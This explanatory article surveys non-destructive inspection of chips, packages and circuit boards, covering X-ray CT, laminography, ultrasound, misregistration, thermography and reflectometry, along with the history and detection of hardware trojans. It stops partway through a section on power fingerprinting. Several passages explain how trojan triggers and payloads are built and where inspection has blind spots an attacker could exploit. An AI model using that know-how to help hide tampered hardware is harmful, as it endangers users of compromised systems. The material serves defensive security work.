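# Detecting hidden defects and hardware trojans in finished chips without destroying them

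## How chips and circuit boards are built, and what can be hidden in them

Non-destructive inspection of electronics means examining a finished chip or circuit board for faults, or for circuitry that does not belong there, while keeping it usable. Manufacturers do this every day to catch bad joints. Security researchers took it up later because a chip passes through many companies before anyone switches it on, and someone along the way could change it. Engineers call such a deliberate, hidden change a hardware trojan. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, dates the first public discussion of trojans to the US Department of Defense in 2005.

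Inspectors can use the same X-ray machine or microscope to look for defects and trojans. Defects occur where the manufacturing process is weak, and engineers learn where those places are. An attacker, however, chooses where to put a trojan, and can do so knowing which instruments the inspector has.

### From a line of logic to a rack of servers

Chip designers start by writing a description of the circuit's logic in a hardware language, specifying which values the circuit stores and how it combines them. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on hardware supply chains from a blockchain research group, gives a one-line example in which output F is the inverse of "(A and B) or (C and D)". Synthesis software turns thousands of such lines into a netlist, which is a list of gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors that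 each perform one logic function. Other software then places the cells, routes the connections, and writes a layout file, usually in GDSII format, that contains the exact shapes of every layer.

Most firms that design chips don't own a factory. They send the layout file to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) stress in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* how much this step depends on trust. The foundry uses the file to make masks, which are patterned plates for projecting each layer's shapes onto a silicon wafer. It forms the transistors first, in the surface of the silicon, then builds a dozen or more layers of wiring on top. Insulator separates the layers, and vertical metal connections called vias join them. The finest wires are in the lowest layers. The transistors, which do the computing, are therefore at the bottom of the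 stack, with all the metal on one side and bare silicon on the other.

Each exposure of the wafer covers a limited area, which limits the size of a die, the single piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Designers get around this limit by putting several dies in one package (*Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding*, 2026). NVIDIA's Rubin, a current AI processor, has two dies of the maximum size, with 336 billion transistors in total, and uses memory chips stacked twelve high. The foundry TSMC makes Rubin on its 3 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. "3 nm" is the name of a process node, or generation of manufacturing, and doesn't have to match any measurement on the chip.

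Inside the package, the connections get coarser in steps. *PlaceIT* (2025) points out that ordinary solder bumps are too far apart to carry the traffic between neighbouring dies. The dies therefore often sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon that mostly holds wiring. Much smaller solder joints called microbumps join the dies to the interposer, and through-silicon vias carry signals and power down through it. Where even microbumps are too coarse, manufacturers use hybrid bonding, which fuses copper pads on two flat surfaces without solder. *Tiny Chiplets Enabled by Packaging Scaling* (Haque, Nalla and colleagues, 2025) collects industry roadmaps for both kinds of joint. Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues expect hybrid bonding to take over once the spacing falls to 10 µm or less (*Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding*, 2026).

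An assembler then solders the package to a circuit board, a laminate of fibreglass and copper with its own wiring layers and vias (plated holes). *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) describes one package in which the interposer connects to its dies through openings 45 µm wide and directly to the board through 1,399 soldered pads spaced 650 µm apart. The board goes into a server, and the server goes into a rack. A Vera Rubin rack holds 72 of the processors and, according to Wccftech's *Here’s a Look at One of the World’s Most Complex AI Systems*, about a million components.

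The table gives typical sizes at each level. The silicon figures come from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) and describe one variant of the 3 nm process. The die size comes from HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026).

| Structure | Typical size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of the narrowest wires | 23 nm | WikiChip Fuse |
| Spacing of transistor gates | 48 nm | WikiChip Fuse |
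| Height of a small standard cell | 143 nm | WikiChip Fuse |
| Spacing of hybrid bonds | 10 µm, falling to 0.5 µm | Haque and colleagues |
| Through-silicon via in a thinned wafer | 1.2 µm wide in a 14 µm wafer | Woychik and colleagues |
| Through-silicon via in an interposer | 10–50 µm wide, 100–300 µm deep | Woychik and colleagues |
| Spacing of microbumps | 70 µm, falling to 10 µm | Haque and colleagues |
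| Spacing of solder bumps under a die or interposer | 150–200 µm | *PlaceIT* |
| Drilled via in a circuit board | a few tenths of a millimetre | common practice |
| Large die | about 800 mm², or 28 mm on a side | HWCooling |
| Server circuit board | tens of centimetres | common practice |

These dimensions determine what each instrument can detect. If a Rubin die were enlarged until neighbouring gates were a millimetre apart, it would be nearly 600 metres wide. An image of a single layer at 10 nm per pixel would need about eight trillion pixels. An instrument that resolves one micrometre can show a bad solder joint or a gap in a large through-silicon via, and it can scan a whole package in reasonable time, but standard cells are far too small for it to resolve. Instruments that can resolve the cells tend to cover only a tiny part of the die at a time.

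### Defects

A few terms describe the accidental faults. A void is a gap in metal or a bonded surface that should be solid. An open via is a via that no longer conducts because of a void, a crack or a failed joint. Delamination is the separation of layers. Misregistration is an offset between features that should line up, such as two wiring layers, or a drilled hole and its copper pad.

In hybrid bonding, a particle a few nanometres across can hold two surfaces apart and trap a void between them, according to Woychik and colleagues. A die that curves one way stretches during bonding, which moves its pads out of line, while a die that curves the other way keeps its pads better aligned but traps air in the middle. Slightly misaligned pads have less copper in contact, which raises the resistance of the joint, and larger misalignment leaves an open circuit. The bonding machine in their tests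 is specified to keep misalignment under 200 nm. Tolerances inside the die are even smaller. WikiChip Fuse reports TSMC data in which a protective layer over the gate lets a contact tolerate misalignment of up to 3 nm in either direction.

Many of these faults are obvious immediately because the part does not work. Partial faults are harder to catch. A via with a void in it may conduct normally during testing, then fail after a few hundred cycles of heating and cooling. Such faults are the main commercial reason for looking inside parts with X-rays or ultrasound.

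### Trojans, and who could insert them

A trojan has a trigger, which is circuitry that detects some condition, and a payload, which is circuitry that acts when the condition holds. *AdaTest* (2022) gives about the simplest possible example, made of two gates. An AND gate takes its inputs from a few of the chip's wires and outputs 1 only when all of them are 1. An XOR gate in the path of an output signal combines that signal with the AND gate's output. It passes the signal unchanged while the AND gate outputs 0 and flips it when the AND gate outputs 1.

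Triggers can also depend on time. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) describes a "time bomb", a k-bit counter that sets off its payload when it reaches 2<sup>k</sup> − 1. A 50-bit counter that steps once a nanosecond takes thirteen days to get there, longer than any factory test. The same survey lists leaks of sensitive information and denial of service as the most common payloads.

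Opportunities to insert a trojan start at the design house. An insider can add one, as can the supplier of a circuit block that the design house buys. An attacker can also insert one through the design software. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, studied what an attacker could do by compromising only the design tools and the outside code those tools depend on. They listed 717 possible attacks by systematically combining categories, so that total reflects conceivable attacks more than practical ones. They rated 60 of the attacks highly feasible and carried out three on a design flow built from open-source tools.

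An attacker at the foundry starts from a finished layout. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) divides adding circuitry to that layout into three tasks: placing the extra components in empty space on the transistor layer, wiring them to each other, and wiring the payload to a signal worth attacking. A crowded layout makes all three harder.

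In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) try to rank the threats from colluding insiders. They score the threat at 10 when the designer, integrator (the party that combines circuit blocks from several sources) and manufacturer all collude, 8 without the manufacturer, and 6 without the designer. They note that the scores only indicate order. They rate designers as more dangerous than manufacturers because designers know which conditions almost never occur inside the chip, while a manufacturer has to add hardware that an inspector might notice. But a manufacturer may not need to add anything. Dorschel and colleagues consider an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another from the same library, and who could be a single foundry employee or someone who intercepts the layout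 file. Other trojans change no visible shape.

Flashbots estimates that as many as ten different parties may handle a chip during packaging and testing. Rekhi and colleagues hold that nobody can insert a trojan into the chip itself once it is packaged. This is reasonable for the silicon of a single die, but a plant that assembles a dozen dies into one package could in principle add or swap one. Circuit boards can be altered for much longer. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of trojans in sensors, includes among its attackers a board assembler or maintenance worker who replaces components, adds a small circuit or alters the copper traces. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that every repair, refurbishment or resale is another hand-over, but considers altered firmware a likelier result of these than altered hardware. NVIDIA's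 count of more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries behind its Vera Rubin systems gives a sense of how many hand-overs there are.

### Why ordinary testing misses a dormant trojan

Every chip goes through functional testing after manufacture, in which a machine applies inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. *T-TER* (2019) describes the purpose of a trojan's trigger as keeping the payload hidden from these tests while leaving it easy for the attacker to set off.

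A trojan's trigger might compare a 64-bit value inside the chip with a secret number. The attacker, who knows the number, could activate the trojan in one try. A tester feeding in a billion random values a second would need 585 years on average, because there are 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, possible values. A full day of testing would have about a 1 in 213,000 chance of finding the trojan. Ten seconds, already a generous allowance for one chip on a production line, would have a chance below one in a billion.

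A million testers working in parallel on identical chips would hit the trigger in about five hours on average. But doubling the trigger to 128 bits takes a few hundred more transistors and multiplies the wait by 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Even if testers hit the trigger, they won't notice the trojan unless its payload does something they are watching for, and a payload that leaks a key by radio emission leaves the chip's outputs correct.

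*AdaTest* uses reinforcement learning to choose better test inputs than random ones. This can help against triggers made from a handful of rarely active signals. The method has little to learn from when a trigger requires all 64 bits to match, because an input that matches 63 of them gives the same output as one that matches none. Manufacturers also test chips through scan chains, which are built-in connections for setting and reading the internal registers. The test patterns exercise each gate in the design, so none of them target gates that someone added later.

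The remaining option is to examine the chip physically. Extra gates draw a little power, delay a few signals, and take up space.

### Errors, and three meanings of "non-destructive"

An inspection can miss a real change (a false negative) or flag a sound part (a false positive). Puschner and colleagues measured both. One team altered the layout files of four chips so that they no longer matched the chips, and another team looked for the mismatches with a scanning electron microscope (SEM). On the densest chip, made at 28 nm, the second team found seven of the ten changes and also flagged 360 cells that were fine. Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the same images with a better method and missed none of the changes. The 360 false positives were a tiny fraction of the nearly 1.5 million cells, but only about one flagged cell in fifty was a real change, and someone has to check every flagged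 cell. The chip area was just under 1 mm², so at the same rate an 800 mm² die full of similar cells would produce about 300,000 false positives.

To get those images, the team milled and etched away the back of each chip, which ruined it. Results from destroyed samples apply to the remaining parts only if all the parts are alike. If someone has tampered with one board in a hundred, an inspector who takes twenty apart has an 82% chance of missing the tampering. This is why there is interest in methods that can check the actual part that goes into service.

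People who call a method "non-destructive" may mean any of three things:

- The part still works afterwards.
- Nobody removed any material to prepare it, so the package is as it left the factory.
- It never came off its board.

A test that leaves a chip working can still damage it, change its behavior or be hard to run on a circuit board. An inspector can grind a die's silicon thin enough for infrared light to pass through, and the chip will still run, but it has lost its lid and most of its thickness. An X-ray scan can leave the package untouched but deliver a dose of radiation that changes how the transistors behave. Power measurements do not harm a chip, but they are much cleaner in a test socket than on a crowded board. The methods in later sections avoid different combinations of these problems, and which problems matter depends on who is testing. A chip maker checking a sample before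 shipment can use a method that works only in a socket. For the owner of ten thousand processors already soldered into servers, whether a method works on the board may be the only consideration.

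## Finding bad vias and misaligned layers with X-rays and ultrasound

Manufacturers mostly use X-rays and ultrasound to look for bad joints inside finished parts. X-rays are good for finding missing metal because the brightness of the image depends on how much material the beam passes through. Ultrasound is good for finding layers that have separated, since the echo depends on whether two surfaces touch.

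### Missing metal in an X-ray image

An X-ray beam weakens as it passes through matter:

I = I<sub>0</sub> · exp(−μt)

Here I<sub>0</sub> is the intensity going in, I is the intensity coming out, t is the material's thickness, and μ is its attenuation coefficient, which depends on the material and the X-ray energy. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory writes μ as the number of atoms per unit volume times the area over which each atom absorbs.

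Suppose a copper via has a void 10 µm across. The X-ray beam that crosses the void passes through 10 µm less copper than the beams beside it, so it comes out brighter by a factor of exp(μ × 10 µm), where μ is copper's attenuation coefficient. The other material in the path doesn't change this ratio, but it does reduce the number of photons that reach the detector. Because photons arrive at random, the count in a pixel that collects N photons on average fluctuates by about √N. If a void changes the brightness by a fraction C, its signal is five times the noise once N reaches (5/C)².

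The table uses coefficients from the National Bureau of Standards' *X-ray Attenuation Coefficients From 10 kev to 100 Mev* (1959) and copper's density, 8.96 g/cm³, from the Particle Data Group's *Atomic and nuclear properties of copper (Cu)*. The coefficients are uncertain by 3 to 5 percent, which is too little to matter here. The last column gives the number of photons the source must send toward each pixel if the beam must also pass through a millimetre of solid copper.

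| X-ray energy | Coefficient (cm²/g) | μ (per cm) | Extra brightness behind the void | Photons needed at the detector | Photons to send through 1 mm of copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 keV | 10.9 | 97.7 | 10.3% | 2,400 | 41 million |
| 60 keV | 1.56 | 14.0 | 1.4% | 126,000 | 510,000 |
| 100 keV | 0.459 | 4.1 | 0.41% | 1.5 million | 2.2 million |

For a via on its own in a thin slab of silicon, 30 keV is better than 100 keV by a factor of about 600. But a lid or the planes of a thick server board can easily add up to a millimetre of copper, which almost no X-rays get through at 30 keV, and 60 keV becomes the best of the three energies. With the same machine, an inspector can therefore get a much better image of a bare package than of the same package under its lid on a board.

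Smaller voids take many more X-rays to find. A void a tenth as wide changes the brightness a tenth as much, so detecting it takes a hundred times as many photons per pixel. The pixels also have to be a tenth as wide, so the same area contains a hundred times as many. Finding 1 µm voids instead of 10 µm ones therefore takes about ten thousand times as many X-rays per unit area. This is why Woychik and colleagues describe X-ray imaging as slow and limited by radiation dose once features approach a micrometre.

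### Magnification and tomography

X-rays are hard to focus with lenses, so most laboratory machines magnify by letting the beam spread out from a small source, pass through the sample and cast an enlarged shadow on a detector. The magnification M is the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to sample. The source's width s blurs the shadow's edges by s(1 − 1/M), measured at the sample.

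Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, simulated a machine for a production line. The sample sits 15 cm from the source and the detector 35 cm beyond it, so the magnification M is 50/15, or 3.3. A source spot 10 µm wide then produces a blur of 7 µm, which is the resolution they give for the machine. A smaller spot would reduce the blur but would also produce fewer X-rays, because a tightly focused electron beam melts the metal target if it carries too much power. A smaller spot also only helps if the magnification is high enough for the detector's pixels to resolve the finer detail. High magnification requires putting the sample very close to the source, which is awkward for a large package that has to rotate.

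The rotation is for computed tomography (CT). A single X-ray image combines everything along each ray, so a solder ball can hide a via behind it. The logarithm of I<sub>0</sub>/I is the total of μ along one ray. A computer can use these totals from many directions to calculate μ at every point in the volume, so an inspector can view any slice.

The scanned volume is usually small. If each pixel covers 0.7 µm of the sample, a detector 2,000 pixels wide covers 1.4 mm, so a die 28 mm on a side would need about 400 scans. Yahyaei and colleagues scanned part of an Nvidia Tesla P100, an older data-centre processor whose dies sit on a silicon interposer, at resolutions of 1.28 µm and 0.7 µm. The finer scan showed the solder bumps and the substrate under the interposer noticeably better, but they still could not make out the interposer's wiring layers, just beneath the microbumps.

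One suggested guideline is that a feature should be two to three times larger than the resolution, because a defect is usually only a fraction of the feature's size. At a resolution of 0.7 µm, the smallest suitable features would be 1.4 to 2.1 µm. Woychik and colleagues report that an interposer's wires are typically 2 µm wide and can be as narrow as 1 µm, so typical wires are at the limit and the narrowest are below it.

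Solder causes a separate problem because it blocks far more X-rays than silicon does. According to National Bureau of Standards figures, a silicon die 700 µm thick passes about 79% of X-rays at 30 keV, while 100 µm of tin, the main ingredient of solder, passes less than 5%. Laboratory sources emit X-rays at a range of energies, and solder removes the low-energy ones first. This raises the beam's average energy, an effect called beam hardening. Simple reconstruction software treats μ as constant along the ray, so beam hardening produces false dark bands and streaks near the solder. Yahyaei and colleagues report these around the large bumps under the interposer, close to the joints that inspectors most want to see.

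Speed matters as much as resolution on a production line. Yahyaei and colleagues give the example of car electronics, where manufacturers must inspect every one of around a million units a year. A single machine running day and night would have 31 seconds for each. The scan that Yahyaei's team simulated uses ten one-second exposures, whereas a detailed CT scan usually takes hundreds of exposures or more.

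In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) describe an X-ray imaging machine they built at NIST from a modified scanning electron microscope. The microscope's electron beam strikes a thin platinum layer on the back of the chip, creating an X-ray source less than 100 nm wide. The source is 10.26 µm from the circuitry and the detector is 256 mm away, which magnifies the image about 25,000 times. The team resolved details of 75 to 80 nm in a chip made on the old 130 nm process. Scanning about 1,200 µm³ took just over ten hours, and they estimate that two hours would have given comparable quality. An earlier detector needed about 240 hours for the same region.

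But two hours for that volume is still very slow. At that rate, imaging an 800 mm² die to the same 3.3 µm depth would take about 500 years. The chip was also no longer intact, because the team had to thin the sample to about 12 µm to get the source close enough. Fonseca and colleagues give the resolution of commercial CT machines as 300 nm to 1 µm, and they see no good option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nm in a manufacturer's own laboratory. Synchrotrons, which are building-sized X-ray sources, have reached 4 nm.

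### Laminography for flat boards

CT works best on objects of similar thickness in every direction. A server board might be 3 mm thick and 300 mm wide, so X-rays travel a hundred times as far through it edge-on as face-on. If half of them get through face-on, the fraction that gets through edge-on is 0.5<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>−30</sup>. The board would also hit the source as it turned unless the board were placed far away, which would lose most of the magnification.

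Laminography avoids both problems by tilting the rotation axis. The board turns roughly in its own plane while the beam passes through it at a slant, so the beam never travels along the board's length. At 45° the path is only 1.4 times the board's thickness. The source can also stay close to a small region of a large board, such as the joints under a processor.

The drawback is poor depth resolution, because the machine never images the board from the side. Fonseca and colleagues, whose machine has a related limit, give a rule of thumb that depth resolution is worse than sideways resolution by a factor of 1/sin(θ/2), where θ is the total angle the views cover. Their views covered 78.5°, which gives a factor of 1.6. With the sample in only one position, the views would have covered 33.5°, giving a factor of 3.5.

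In images of a circuit board, blur in depth makes copper from one layer appear faintly in the next. *LaminoDiff* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can hide which layer a feature belongs to, whether a via is continuous, and where an unused stub of via ends. A thin horizontal crack across a via is especially hard to see because copper above and below can blur into the gap and make it look solid. The paper uses a generative model to improve the reconstruction and notes that the paired measurements for training such software are often unavailable in industry.

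### Ultrasound and thin gaps

A scanning acoustic microscope sends short pulses of ultrasound through water into a part and records the echoes. An echo arises wherever the acoustic impedance Z changes. Z is a material's density times the speed of sound in it. For a wave going from material 1 into material 2, the reflected fraction of the wave's amplitude is

R = (Z<sub>2</sub> − Z<sub>1</sub>) / (Z<sub>2</sub> + Z<sub>1</sub>)

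In textbook values, Z is about 20 million kg/m²s for silicon, 42 million for copper and just over 400 for air. From silicon into copper, R is 0.35, and because the reflected fraction of the power is R², about 13% of the power comes back. From silicon into air, R is −0.99996 and nearly all the power comes back. The minus sign means that the echo is inverted. When a pulse travels from a chip's plastic casing into silicon, a good bond gives an upright echo and a gap gives an inverted one.

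The formula assumes that the air goes on indefinitely, while a delamination may be far thinner than a wavelength. For a gap of thickness d, with λ the wavelength in air, the fraction of the power that crosses to the other side is

T = 1 / [1 + ¼(Z<sub>1</sub>/Z<sub>2</sub> − Z<sub>2</sub>/Z<sub>1</sub>)² · sin²(2πd/λ)]

At 100 MHz, sound in air has a wavelength of 3.4 µm. An air gap between two pieces of silicon can be much thinner than that and still block ultrasound, because the acoustic impedances of silicon and air are so different. A 0.1 µm gap lets through only about one part in 20 million of the sound energy. The same gap would brighten a 30 keV X-ray image by about 0.003%, which is too little to detect. This is why manufacturers check bonded surfaces with ultrasound.

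Ultrasound is much worse at showing how wide a gap is. The focused spot can't be much smaller than the wavelength in the water, which is about 15 µm at 100 MHz and 1.5 µm at 1 GHz. Higher frequencies are difficult to use because water's absorption of sound rises with the square of the frequency. One millimetre of water absorbs about 40% of the power at 100 MHz, and at 1 GHz it would let through less than one part in 10<sup>21</sup>. A gigahertz lens therefore has to sit within tens of micrometres of the part and can only show structure near the surface. Inspectors looking through a thick plastic casing often use frequencies well below 100 MHz and accept a coarser image.

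### Misregistration in circuit boards

A board maker etches copper patterns onto thin sheets, stacks them, presses them together under heat, then drills holes through the stack and plates the holes with copper. Each hole should pass through the middle of a copper pad on every layer it connects to. The board shrinks in the press, and its layers can shift by different amounts. In *A Comparison of Registration Errors Amongst Suppliers of Printed Circuit Boards*, Sood and Sindjui define a hole's misregistration as the largest offset between the centrelines of its pads. The causes they list include unstable base material, badly punched layers and worn holes in the artwork.

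The annular ring is the copper left around a hole. A 0.30 mm hole centred in a pad 0.50 mm in diameter leaves a ring (0.50 − 0.30)/2 = 0.10 mm wide. If the hole is 0.07 mm off centre, the ring narrows to 0.03 mm on one side but still makes a connection. At an offset of 0.10 mm, the edge of the hole touches the edge of the pad. Beyond that, part of the hole lies outside the pad, which board makers call breakout.

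They measure breakout as the angle spanned by the part of the hole's edge that lies outside the pad. The cosine of half that angle is (R² − d² − r²)/(2dr), where R is the pad's radius, r is the hole's radius and d is the offset. In this example, the hole just touches the pad's edge at an offset of 0.10 mm. At 0.12 mm the breakout is about 90°, so the hole has lost a quarter of its contact, and at 0.20 mm it is 180°. The hole may also come too close to a neighbouring trace and cause a short.

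Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the board is for. The trade association IPC sorts boards into three classes, with class 3 for the most demanding uses. Sierra Circuits, a board maker, says class 2 allows a 90° breakout if the copper connection remains wide enough, but neither class 2 nor class 3 allows a 180° breakout. For designs that can't tolerate any breakout, the company recommends a ring of at least 5 mils (0.127 mm), slightly more than in the example.

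The traditional check is to saw through a hole and look at it under a microscope. To avoid sawing up products, manufacturers add small test patterns, called coupons, at the edge of the panel from which they cut the boards. IPC (2022) lists a coupon for each property, including a coupon K for the spacing between plated holes and copper on inner layers. Jewler (2017) objects in *PCB Signal Integrity Optimization Using X-ray Metrology* that coupons often represent the working part of a panel poorly. Jewler writes for a company that sells X-ray equipment, but the point is reasonable, since a press can shift the middle of a panel differently from its edge. Coupons also can't reveal changes someone makes to a single board after manufacture.

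X-rays can measure the buried pads directly. Sood and Sindjui, at NASA, ordered twenty sixteen-layer boards from each of two sites of the same supplier. Each board had test patterns of a copper ring on one layer and a solid disc on another, which should have been concentric when seen from above. They X-rayed every pattern and used software to measure the distance between the two centres. The most common offset was about 0.75 mil (19 µm) at one site and 1.25 mils (32 µm) at the other. Both are small compared with the 0.10 mm ring in the example, although drilling errors add to them.

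The offsets were largest between layers seven to nine positions apart. They were smallest between the two central layers and between the two outermost ones, which had shifted almost identically. An inspector who compared only the outermost layers would have concluded that the boards were aligned. At one site, layers 3 and 4 were unusually far out of line. The X-ray images were not enough to explain why, and Sood and Sindjui thought finding the cause would take destructive analysis.

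Parallax can distort this kind of measurement. In IPC's test method, *X-Ray (Radiography), Multilayer Printed Wiring* (1997), operators line up the beam, the sample and the detector to prevent this. If two layers are 1.6 mm apart, the source is 100 mm away and the pattern is 5 mm off the beam's centre line, perfectly aligned pads appear 80 µm out of line, more than twice the typical offset that the NASA team measured at either site.

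### Stacked chips

The stacked memory in AI processors is called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and through-silicon vias connect its dies. It has the familiar faults on a smaller scale: voids in the vias, microbumps with too little solder, and misaligned or separated layers. These faults matter more in HBM because one bad joint can ruin a whole stack. If each of twelve bonding steps succeeds 99% of the time, only 89% of the stacks are good. Woychik and colleagues add that some stacks are made by bonding entire wafers together, so a defective die on one wafer spoils any good dies above and below it.

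A laboratory CT scan can resolve a through-silicon via 10 µm wide and a void that takes up a fair part of it, but scanning every via this way is much harder. *Advanced 3D Imaging Approach to TSV/TGV Metrology and Inspection* (2025) criticizes electron microscopes and X-ray machines for their low speed and the cost of maintenance and radiation shielding. It proposes inspecting vias in silicon and glass wafers with visible and near-infrared light instead, working out their shape from images taken under different lighting. This is useful while the wafer is still accessible, but less so once metal and other dies cover the vias.

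Hybrid bonds, which join copper pads without solder, are even harder to inspect. Woychik and colleagues report that at the finest spacings, an offset of tens of nanometres can make the pads partly or completely miss each other, and that modern bonding machines place dies to within 50 nm. A CT machine with a resolution of 300 nm can't confirm such an alignment, so manufacturers have to control it during bonding, with optical sensors on the bonding machine.

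Ultrasound finds voids between the layers, but a stack of thin dies produces many echoes in quick succession. Woychik and colleagues show a stack of eight wafers, each 14 µm thick. Sound takes about 3.3 nanoseconds to cross that much silicon and return, while one cycle at 100 MHz lasts 10 nanoseconds, so echoes from neighbouring layers overlap. Separating them takes 300 MHz or more, but less sound reaches the lower layers at those frequencies. A gap near the top also reflects nearly all the sound, hiding any fault directly beneath it.

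In an industry survey, *Failure Analysis in Transition* (2026), engineers who investigate failures rated sharper non-destructive imaging of buried structures highest among the proposed improvements, at 8.18 out of 10. Automated detection and classification of defects with machine learning came next, at 7.27.

### Locating a fault with heat and electrical echoes

Searching a whole package at high resolution is slow, so it helps to know roughly where the fault is. Lock-in thermography finds places where current produces unexpected heat. The operator switches the supply voltage on and off at a fixed rate, perhaps a few times a second, while an infrared camera films the part. Software keeps only the temperature changes that occur at the same rate. Random noise averages out over thousands of frames, so changes well under a thousandth of a degree become visible. Heat from a deeper source takes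 longer to reach the surface, so the delay between the voltage and the warming indicates roughly how deep the source is. The method works well for short circuits and for joints that conduct badly, but a completely open via carries no current, so it doesn't heat up.

Engineers find complete opens with time-domain reflectometry, in which they send a fast voltage step into a connection and record the reflection. The reflected fraction, R, follows the same formula as for ultrasound, with electrical impedance in place of acoustic impedance. At a break the impedance is practically infinite, so R is +1 and the whole step returns. At a short to ground R is −1. Signals travel through ordinary board material at about 150 mm per nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 picoseconds puts the break 15 mm along the line. A step that takes 35 picoseconds to rise can separate features roughly 3 mm apart.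 That is enough to tell whether the fault is in the board or the package, but locating it within the package takes a much faster pulse.

Reflectometry is also one of the few methods here that can work on a board in place, if there is a connector or test point to attach to. Engineers compare the reflected signal with one from a working part, because every bend and via produces a small echo even without a defect.

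### Sorting the images automatically

A million microbumps are too many to inspect by eye. The review *Toward Digital Twins in 3D IC Packaging* (2026) describes a system by Pahwa and colleagues that finds each microbump in a three-dimensional X-ray image and measures its diameter and height, despite noise and beam hardening. Software like this makes it possible to check every joint against its intended dimensions. It has to be very accurate, since wrongly flagging one good joint in ten thousand means a hundred false positives in a package with a million joints.

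Examples of defects are often scarce, since a well-run factory makes few defective parts. One solution is to produce defects deliberately. *Masked Autoencoder Self Pre-Training for Defect Detection in Microelectronics* (2025) uses a public set of acoustic images of solder joints under 1,800 LEDs. The set was made by ageing the joints through up to 1,500 cycles between −40 °C and 125 °C and imaging each one at five stages, which gave 9,000 images. The paper's model first learns to fill in hidden patches of these images, then learns to recognise damage. This reduces the number of images that need labelling by hand.

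Woychik and colleagues also suggest using one neural network to generate artificial images of defects for training another. They further suggest building the physics of sound waves into a network that cleans up acoustic images, so that it is less likely to add structure that isn't there. But artificial defects are only as varied as the real ones they are based on, and a classifier trained on thousands of examples of voids, cracks and delamination isn't trained to flag a cleanly made extra wire.

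### Why a trojan is harder to find than a defect

Electrical testing narrows the search for defects. An open via breaks a connection that the design needs, so a continuity test will often reveal it and identify the broken connection. The inspector then has to image only that path instead of the whole board. Repeated heating and cooling also exposes many partial faults. A dormant trojan leaves all the intended connections working, so it passes a continuity test, and thermal cycling won't make it fail.

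Attackers also have the advantage of choosing where to make a change. Yahyaei and colleagues propose design rules that would keep features visible to X-rays, such as spacing the interposer's wires at least three times the machine's resolution apart. Designers can follow these rules to make inspection easier, but an attacker could use them to find places where inspection fails, such as fine wiring under a row of solder bumps, and put an extra connection there.

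The most basic difference is that finding a trojan takes more prior knowledge than finding a void in a via. A void is a defect wherever it appears, so someone who has never seen the design can recognise it. A trojan consists of sound metal and working transistors, so in an image it looks like any other part of the chip. To see that it doesn't belong, the inspector has to compare the chip with its design files or with another chip that is known to be clean.

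## Comparing a chip's power use and timing with a trusted chip, from 2005

In February 2005, a task force advising the US Secretary of Defense warned that the military could no longer be sure what was in its chips. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), traces the problem to the economics of chip making. Taiwan already had about two-thirds of the world's foundry capacity. The Pentagon's share of the chip market had shrunk from 7% in the 1970s to 1 or 2%, so it had little say in where companies built factories. The task force feared that a foreign foundry could insert a trojan. "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication," it wrote, because neither electrical tests nor taking chips apart could reliably reveal a change.

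In an appendix slide, Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, rated foreign-made chips "unlikely to be verifiable by non-destructive testing". Trying every input would take too long, and an imaging method would have to resolve single transistors through the package and the upper wiring. Goodall suggested comparing the cost of such checking with the cost of a small factory.

The Pentagon's short-term answer was to pay in advance for capacity at a foundry with security-cleared staff. For the longer term, its research agency, DARPA, started the TRUST in Integrated Circuits programme. According to Defense Industry Daily, DARPA awarded three-year contracts in late 2007, and a successor programme, IRIS, followed. Dean Collins, deputy director of the DARPA office in charge, assumed that the attacker would be a nation state with a modern chip industry and plenty of patience (*DARPA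 “TRUST in IC’s” Effort*, 2007). Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008) quotes Collins as saying that an attacker could do "very interesting things with an extra 1,000 transistors", which would probably go unnoticed among a billion. According to Collins's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008), MIT Lincoln Laboratory led a red team, another team produced test chips, and contractors had to find the changes on larger chips and in less time each year.

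DARPA scored each method by its chance of detecting a change and its chance of raising a false alarm. *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) gives the first-year targets for chips from an untrusted foundry. A contractor had to detect 90% of the altered transistors, wrongly flag no more than 1 in 1,000, and check a chip of 100,000 transistors within 480 hours.

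Proving that a method meets the false-alarm target takes many tests. A method that wrongly flags exactly 1 item in 1,000 has a 10% chance of testing 2,302 clean items without a mistake, so it takes that many error-free results to be 90% confident. Microscope imaging can produce all of those results from one chip because each transistor counts as a separate test. A power measurement gives only one result per chip, so it needs 2,302 clean chips. Wilt and colleagues warned that whole-chip methods would need many test chips, and few researchers have had anywhere near that number.

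### Power fingerprints

Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007), in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, proposed the first general method for checking the chips that go into service. It relies on a side channel, a physical quantity such as power draw that reveals what a circuit is doing:

1. Take a few chips from the batch, run fixed inputs through them many times, and record how much power they draw from moment to moment.
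2. Take those same chips apart and compare them with the design. If they are clean, their recordings become the fingerprint.
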